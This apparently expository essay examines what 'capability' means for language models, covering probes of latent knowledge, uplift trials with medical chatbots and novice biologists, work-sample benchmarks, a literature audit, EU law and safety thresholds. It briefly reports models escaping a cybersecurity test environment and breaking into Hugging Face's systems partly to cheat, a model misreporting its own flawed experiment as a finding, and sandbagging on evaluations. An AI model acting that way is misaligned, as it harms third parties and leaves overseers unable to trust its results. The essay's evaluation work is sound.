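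It is hard to tell what knowledge an ordinary model has when it answers wrongly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, addressed this by training the knowledge into their models. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. With "Bob", for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 34 = 67.

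They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best probe, a supervised one trained with the right answers, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. Burns and colleagues' method recovered only 15% on Bob's harder questions when it was trained on a mixture of all the examples, as its designers had intended.

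One reason is that any property that reliably distinguishes the two statements in a pair can satisfy their formula, so a probe may find one that is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) shows that this remains a problem for newer methods. On a set of political claims, nearly all the methods tested followed the claims' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

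Even supervised probes may not detect truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the signal for truthfulness takes a different route and depends on patterns in the answer the model has just written. A probe that works well on facts a model knows may therefore be much less reliable on other questions.

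The most careful measurement of hidden knowledge is in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which compares scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a probe. It uses about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or married a certain person. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one and measures the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. With two right answers and five wrong ones, there are ten pairs, so a method that ranks eight correctly gets 0.8.

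The probe showed more knowledge than any output-based method in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases the researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could pick it out. People can similarly recognise a name on a list when they can't recall it. Such a model may know the fact in some sense, but it can't yet give a user the answer. The probe can help only when the right answer is among the samples. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest made the models about 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than taking their single most likely answer.

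Signals inside a model are more convincing evidence of an ability when a new prompt brings it out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect tampering with its own activations. They added a concept, such as death or music, to the activations for the first part of a conversation, removed it and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had injected nothing. But when they converted the activations of earlier layers directly into word probabilities, they found a clear "yes" signal that peaked a few layers before the end and then faded.

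Adding a document on how a model might detect such tampering raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. With suitable prompts, the model could identify most of the nine concepts tested, though it never recognised cats or bread. The model also answered "yes" more often after an injection to some confusing questions unrelated to tampering, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so general uncertainty may explain part of the effect.

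The signal did not indicate which prompt would work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar fading signal, but the same document cut the model's accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%. The general problem is predicting which abilities better prompts or fine-tuning could bring out of a model, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it as unsolved.

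## Trials and work samples of models in use

A software company that hopes to use a model for contract work cares more about what its staff and customers will get done with it than about what happens inside the network. That a model can do a task doesn't imply that a particular person can do it with the model, or the reverse. For example, a model might draft a sound lease whenever the prompt mentions the tenant's dog, the damp in the kitchen and the plan to sublet. A landlord who doesn't realise that these things matter will leave them out and get a lease that doesn't cover them. Conversely, a program that only translates can't draft a lease, but a lawyer who knows no Portuguese can use it to produce one in Portuguese.

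A person who succeeds with a model might have succeeded without it. Researchers therefore need a comparison group without the tool to measure "uplift", the improvement that a tool makes to what people can do. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the groups should differ on average only in that respect. A trial also tests a model with the prompts that real people write, whereas Jo and Wilson had to assume that their rewordings resembled natural ones.

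### Members of the public with medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial in which people did much worse with the help of language models than the models did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

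The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action when given the case |
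|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. People chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and having a model made no significant difference.

Information was lost when participants described the case to the model and again when they used its suggestions. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full case but only 69% of the time in conversation, mainly because participants left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a relevant condition had come up, no more than about half of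 the participants included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Some failures clearly came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

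Responsibility is less clear when a participant leaves out a symptom. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. These models could name likely conditions from a full description, but if giving medical advice includes interviewing, they lacked part of that ability. The dispute over counting in letter puzzles involved a similar choice about how to define the ability.

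The comparison with the models alone may be slightly unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and the participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

Testing the models on exam questions or with simulated patients would not have predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and they did well on different cases.

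Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some researchers and officials worry that language models could help people with little training make dangerous viruses. By mid-2025, models were outscoring experts on written tests of the relevant knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical work with viruses, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, according to Götting and colleagues (2025), who built the test.

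Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models of that generation, including o3, would help beginners do laboratory work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the web. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

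The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce an engineered virus carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein. Together they simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. If the models had nearly doubled the true rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

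Partial progress is more informative. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It suggests that the models probably helped a little and that a very large benefit is unlikely.

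Records of what participants did suggest where the help fell short. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which is a failure of the models, at least with the prompts that beginners wrote. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This may be because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would be a limitation of the interface. Some users also missed chances to get help, since 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for analysis.

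People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

Written tests overstate how much models help novices, plausibly because experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Similarly, in Mandelkern's example, Jim has the autopilot button in front of him but doesn't know which one it is.

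The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and its participants had only four hours of training in using language models. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Someone with more practice and better tools might get much more out of the same models.

### When a null result is about the model

Suppose the software company runs a trial of its own and finds that lawyers with a model draft contracts no better than lawyers without one. It should first check whether the trial was large enough to detect a useful difference, and whether the lawyers had room to improve on the task. If nearly everyone in the control group already drafts sound contracts, even an excellent model can't raise the success rate much.

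If the trial passes those checks, the company can give the model the same jobs directly, with all the relevant details, and have lawyers examine the drafts. Bad drafts would suggest that the model is the problem. If the drafts are good, the company should read the transcripts from the trial to see whether the lawyers left out the terms of the deal or replaced the model's good clauses with worse ones.

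Reading transcripts gives only a likely explanation, which a second trial can test by keeping the same model and changing something else. Half of the lawyers could enter the terms in a form before the model starts to draft. If their contracts are better than the other half's, the model was already able to produce better drafts, and the original interface limited its performance. In the medical trial, participants would have named a relevant condition in about 69% of cases if they had adopted every relevant suggestion, with no change to the models.

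Null results also go out of date faster than positive ones. A newer model might help people with a task even if a 2024 model didn't, whereas if the 2024 model did help, a better one probably will too, unless its developer has added restrictions or made it harder to use. The medical trial's results came out 16 months after its last participant finished, and the biology trial's came out after six months. Both trials tested models that are now well behind the best.

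However, GPT-4o already scored 94.7% on naming conditions, so better medical knowledge could hardly have improved that result. Newer models would have to help people mainly by asking better questions and making the important suggestion stand out. It would take another trial to find out whether they do. Practice might also matter, since each participant in the medical trial handled at most two cases.

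### Freelance projects

Employers often ask job applicants for a work sample, a piece of work like the job itself. Researchers can test a model the same way, by giving it a real assignment and judging the result as a client would. This removes most of the user's influence on the result, because every model gets the same brief.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Most call for visual or audio work, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a musical arrangement. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

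In October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

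Better test conditions may explain part of this rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to time and software, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% under the newest conditions, well below Fable 5. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more. Differences between the models therefore seem to account for much of the increase.

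Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% means that it did that share of the projects at least as well as a professional and fell short on the rest. A client can't easily tell in advance whether it will succeed on a new project. The length of the job is little help, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models it tested couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

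The score also depends on how carefully graders inspect the work. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Graders would notice the mismatch only if they opened the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human graders, at about 3%. But it passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress even though its percentages were wrong.

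Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham point out that each project comes with a complete brief and the necessary files, and that the AI delivers its work without asking the client any questions. Real clients often change their minds or forget to mention something, much as participants in the medical trial left out symptoms. A work sample with a complete brief can't show how a model copes with these changes and omissions.

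Scores on professional work also vary greatly with the kind of work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. GPT-5.2 Pro equalled or beat human experts on 74% of GDPval, OpenAI's set of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. The grading methods also differed, so these percentages don't measure exactly how much harder one kind of work is than another. For the company that wants contracts, the corporate law tasks are the most relevant, but even those may differ from its own work.

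### Epoch AI's own work

An organisation can avoid that problem by testing models on its own tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used a checklist of the standards they expect of human employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these standards on average.

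These were still failures by Epoch's standards, because a human employee who submitted the same work would have had to redo at least part of it. The standards the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The work could still be useful to an expert who read the report carefully, caught the error and fixed the experiment, but someone who trusted the report would draw a false conclusion about the tested models' abilities.

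The average also leaves out some of what the models can do. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that models do well, the models' average score can stay low even as more of the organisation's work is automated.

In November, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, another reason to be wary of using models as graders.

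A single scale can hide differences between kinds of work, so the 17-point gap doesn't show that the index is wrong. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation with its own house style, and the other model does better on other samples. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but rates it bad at software engineering.

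A law firm choosing between these models could take contracts it has already completed, give each model the original instructions and ask partners to judge the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. It would need a fair number of contracts. If a model produces acceptable drafts for 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar jobs runs from about 51% to 91%. The firm would also have to decide whether the partners should judge the raw drafts or the contracts its junior lawyers produce from them. A model with worse drafts could lead to better contracts if its mistakes are easier to spot.

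## How papers, companies and laws use the word

A law firm that doesn't run its own tests has to rely on published claims, as do most doctors, officials and journalists. A claim may come from a paper that tested one model with one prompt, or from a law with its own definition of "capability". To use the claim, the reader has to work out which model it covers, under what conditions, and what "capability" means in it.

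### How far papers lag behind the best models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. The figures here come from the September revision of the audit, which was first posted in May 2026. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "GPT" or "large language model", and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a category for everything else. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a readable copy, then checked a sample by hand.

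The median gap between the most capable model each paper tested and the best public model at the time of the tests was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was widest in education (12.63) and narrowest in scientific reasoning (3.09), and it grew by about four points a year. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models tested in papers improved about two thirds as fast.

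The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a usable index value, it was 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than most, but the figure of 10.45 is clearly much less certain than the existence of a gap. As the researchers acknowledge, some gap was almost guaranteed, because a paper can't test a public model that is better than the best public model.

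The name "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI has used it for a product that has run on many different models. When a paper gave no version, the audit counted the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Under this rule, 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 counted as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Assigning the model by the paper's date instead lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

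Some researchers also tested a weaker model when its developer already offered a stronger one of about the same age. The audit found 4,014 such papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points between the two models. This figure is also fragile, because it depends on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were exactly 90 days apart by the audit's dates, the maximum allowed. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, which puts the pair over the limit and lowers the median to 8.54.

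### What papers leave out

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, a setting that makes them work through intermediate steps before answering. It can greatly change their scores, yet only 2.2% of abstracts about such models stated whether it was on. Full papers did only slightly better. The table shows what share of full papers reported each detail, counting only those to which it applied.

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
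|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Papers specify the model more often than the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

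To illustrate how much these details could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. They apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and reasoning, and end up at 9.9%. This calculation is only suggestive, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. The SWE-agent experiment is better evidence because it changed only the scaffold.

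The amount of detail a paper gives about its test doesn't show how good the test was. Researchers may have given a model tools without mentioning it, or they may have described a poor prompt completely.

### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini with a single plain prompt, without reasoning or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. Although nobody has lied, the claim now covers models that the study didn't test.

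They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make a claim about AI or language models in general, with a 95% range from 47.3% to 57.9%. This is higher than the share that DeepSeek's model flagged, which was about 42%. In the hand-checked sample, it caught about 75% of the abstracts that made such claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. The true share should therefore be roughly

(0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 53%.

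The answer also depends on the researchers' judgment. It is 50.2% using only one researcher's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. The odds that an abstract makes a general claim rose by about 23% a year.

In the fields where the audit expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had a gap in their elicitation or in how they reported it, and made a general claim without any human comparison. A looser definition of the last problem raises the figure to 36.8%. The audit found no sign that papers with unfavourable conclusions used the oldest models. Their gap to the best model was 0.29 points smaller than that of favourable papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

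The audit can't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any experiments with better models. It also treats all general claims alike, although testing ten leading models supports a claim about "AI" much better than testing one weak model. The search was also incomplete, finding about 60% of the relevant papers in two topic areas that the researchers checked.

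As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the claim is about the best available models, the models people commonly use, or one particular class of model. They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

### High-impact capabilities in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Whether a model poses one depends largely on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

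This definition ranks models without explaining what a capability is. The word "recorded" suggests demonstrated performance, since nobody can record an ability that no test has shown. Taken literally, the definition also allows a model to lose its high-impact capabilities without changing. GPT-5, with an index value of 150, was among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By November 2026 the record was 174, so GPT-5 no longer matched the most advanced models, although it could still do everything it had done before.

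The Act's definition of a general-purpose model uses two senses of capability. The model must be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is an ability. Developers must also be able to build it into many other products, which is a potential for use.

To avoid relying entirely on tests, the Act presumes in *Article 51* that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This uses the amount of training as a proxy for what the model can do. The number of operations is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone finding the right prompt. But the threshold stays fixed while the best models improve, unless the European Commission amends it, so it could cover more and more models that are far from the best. The drafters of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties, and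 warned that the threshold may not stay appropriate.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does *not* pose a systemic risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Showing that safeguards reduce the risk isn't enough. The blog points out that it can be hard to demonstrate that unexpected abilities have not appeared and will not appear.

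*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more direct method. It derives a general measure of capability from models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few dimensions along which the scores differ most. Officials could then see which models are near the top. This method fits the word "recorded" well, but it carries over any weakness in the original tests, so a model that its developer tested carelessly could look less capable than it is.

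### Elicitation in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) deals with that weakness by requiring elicitation. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, in order to measure the full range that "can likely be attained". Affordances are roughly what a model's surroundings let it do, such as send email.

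The word "enhance" covers both revealing a latent ability and teaching a new one. This breadth makes sense for a safety assessment, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care whether the ability was latent or new. But the same result would be ambiguous as evidence for a scientific claim about what the model could do before the elicitation.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, summarises the code's more detailed requirements in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation must be at least state of the art and must guard against deception by the model, which under the code includes deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. It must also match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. These can call for different tests, because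 a criminal group might fine-tune a stolen model for weeks while a customer might type one line into a website. The institute also compared what companies reported doing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in some of its tests on biological and other weapons.

In a risk assessment, the code also uses "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. Harding and Sharadin would call a fine-tuned version a new model. The code's rule prevents a developer from using that distinction to test only the version that refuses a task and then report that "the model" can't do it. When the code compares one model with another, however, it means a single version of each.

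Besides good elicitation, the code requires internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is accurate for the test setting. Developers can support this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of the outputs. A result has external validity if it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The medical trial showed that a result can be accurate for the test setting but a poor guide to other settings, since the models did much better alone than people did with their help.

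### "In specific conditions"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts published in February, defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks or functions that something can perform, "and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". This is the ability sense, made relative to the test conditions. Under this definition, a model may have the capability to draft leases with a clause library but not without one.

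The glossary also defines sandbagging as performing "below its capabilities on evaluations". By this definition, a model that deliberately fails a test still has the capability under those conditions, even though it doesn't show it. The two entries are consistent only if "can perform" means something like "would perform if it tried", which brings back the conditional analysis.

The glossary also describes inference-time scaling, or giving a model more computing power while it works, as *improving* a system's capabilities. On Harding and Sharadin's account, extra tokens change only the background conditions, and the model could do the task all along. Both accounts imply the same results for a given amount of computing power. But a reader who sees that a company "improved the model's capabilities" can't tell whether the company trained it further or just let it run longer.

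### What a model enables someone to do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* in August 2026. Musheno asks what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. This is the "potential for use" sense, as in the example of the country that bought uranium.

Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. The actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and the model may add others. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the outcome behind it isn't necessarily worse. On this account, a skill is dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The same model could therefore be dangerous when used by a well-equipped laboratory but nearly useless to a novice.

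Results from biology illustrate the difference. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used a leading model. If 20% would have succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would have succeeded with the model. But the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on whether people completed the work itself. In another project, researchers used models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and got 16 that worked. They were experts with specially trained models and a laboratory, so they already had most of what the work required.

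Musheno wants evaluations to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the obstacle that the model removes, and how much removing it changes the speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise involved. Musheno also wants them to state what people must still do, what physical limits remain, and whether the same skill helps defenders. Such an evaluation is much more informative than a benchmark score, but it requires a separate assessment for each kind of actor. The actor can also be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, partly to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

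AI companies have written many of their own safety thresholds in the same sense. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) similarly refers to the help a model gives people with low to medium resources. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Yet much of the evidence companies collect, such as scores on written questions, is about ability. A trial with novices would provide more direct evidence, but it takes months.

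### Thresholds and evidence of absence

A safety threshold usually comes with a commitment of the form "if the model can do X, we will add these safeguards". To release a model without them, the developer needs evidence that the model can't do X. But a model may fail a test only because nobody found the right prompt.

One response is to leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework calls for lighter and fuller tests at set points in development, state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

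It is hard to decide how large a margin should be. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of laboratory problems, and the current model solves 40 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. If better elicitation has added up to 15 points to earlier models' scores, the true figure could plausibly be 65%, so a 20-point gap isn't enough. The company can calculate the allowance for sampling error from the number of problems. The allowance for elicitation comes only from experience, and a new technique or a larger token budget could raise the score by more than that. The margin must also cover whatever the model gains from new tools or further training before the next test.

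The other response is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent two months later. A headline such as "company admits its AI can help make bioweapons" would misreport such a decision, because the developer hasn't shown that the model can do this, only failed to rule it out.

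A developer that treats a model as past a capability threshold no longer needs to prove that the model lacks the ability. It only has to show that its safeguards work, which is a claim about one deployment and is easier to test. However, the safeguards may also block legitimate biologists, and the developer faces the same problem of proving that an ability is missing at the next threshold.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show both stages. In September, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The second judgment requires evidence that the model lacks a capability, which is especially hard to get here because nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that doesn't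 exist yet. CSIS also notes that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. If each new model gains about five points on a test, a 15-point margin gives the developer two or three models' warning. But a model that gains 30 points at once goes from well below the threshold to well above it, and tests on its predecessor will not have shown that the jump was coming. Testing the new model before release would still help, as long as the test measures the ability that has jumped.

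### Reading "the model is not capable of X"

Suppose a report states that a model is not capable of drafting a commercial lease. In the ability sense, the claim would read:

*With the prompts, tools and budgets that the evaluators tried, this version of the model did not reliably draft a sound lease, even when it attempted to.*

To test this, evaluators should develop prompts on one set of leases, then use the best ones on another set. They should provide the tools a drafter would normally have, raise the token budget until results stop improving, and count refusals separately from bad drafts. Lawyers should grade the drafts without knowing which ones came from the model. The report should give the exact model version, date, reasoning setting, tools, budget, prompts and number of attempts. If the model fails on all 60 leases in the second set, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate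 still reaches 6%. That range applies only to similar leases under the same conditions. Jo and Wilson would also want to know whether the score is for the best wording or the average across many wordings.

In the sense of potential for a use, the claim is about people as well:

*Lawyers at this firm, with their usual templates and this model, do not produce sound leases noticeably more often than they do without it.*

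This requires a randomised trial, and the firm has to decide beforehand what counts as noticeable. If 60% of leases are sound without the model and the firm would care about a rise to 70%, it needs roughly 350 leases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The report should describe the lawyers, their training with the model and what the comparison group used, and give the confidence interval for the difference. If that interval includes a ten-point improvement, it is still unknown whether the model is useful to the firm.

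In the sense of a capacity to be affected by a treatment, the claim must name the treatment:

*Fine-tuning this model on up to 5,000 good leases, by the methods that the engineers tried, does not turn it into one that drafts sound leases.*

Here someone has to train the model and test it on new leases. The engineers should also run the same training on a similar model that is known to respond to it, since a fault in the training could make any model look unteachable. The report should describe the data, methods and computing power, and show whether scores were still rising when training stopped. The claim that LittleLearner fails at Grade 8 mathematics is of this kind, and it holds only for the training that Li and colleagues tried.

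Which version matters depends on the decision. A firm that buys access to the model through a website can ignore the third. If X were helping to make a weapon and the developer planned to publish the parameters, the developer would need evidence for all three, because anyone could then write their own prompts, use their own equipment and train the model further.

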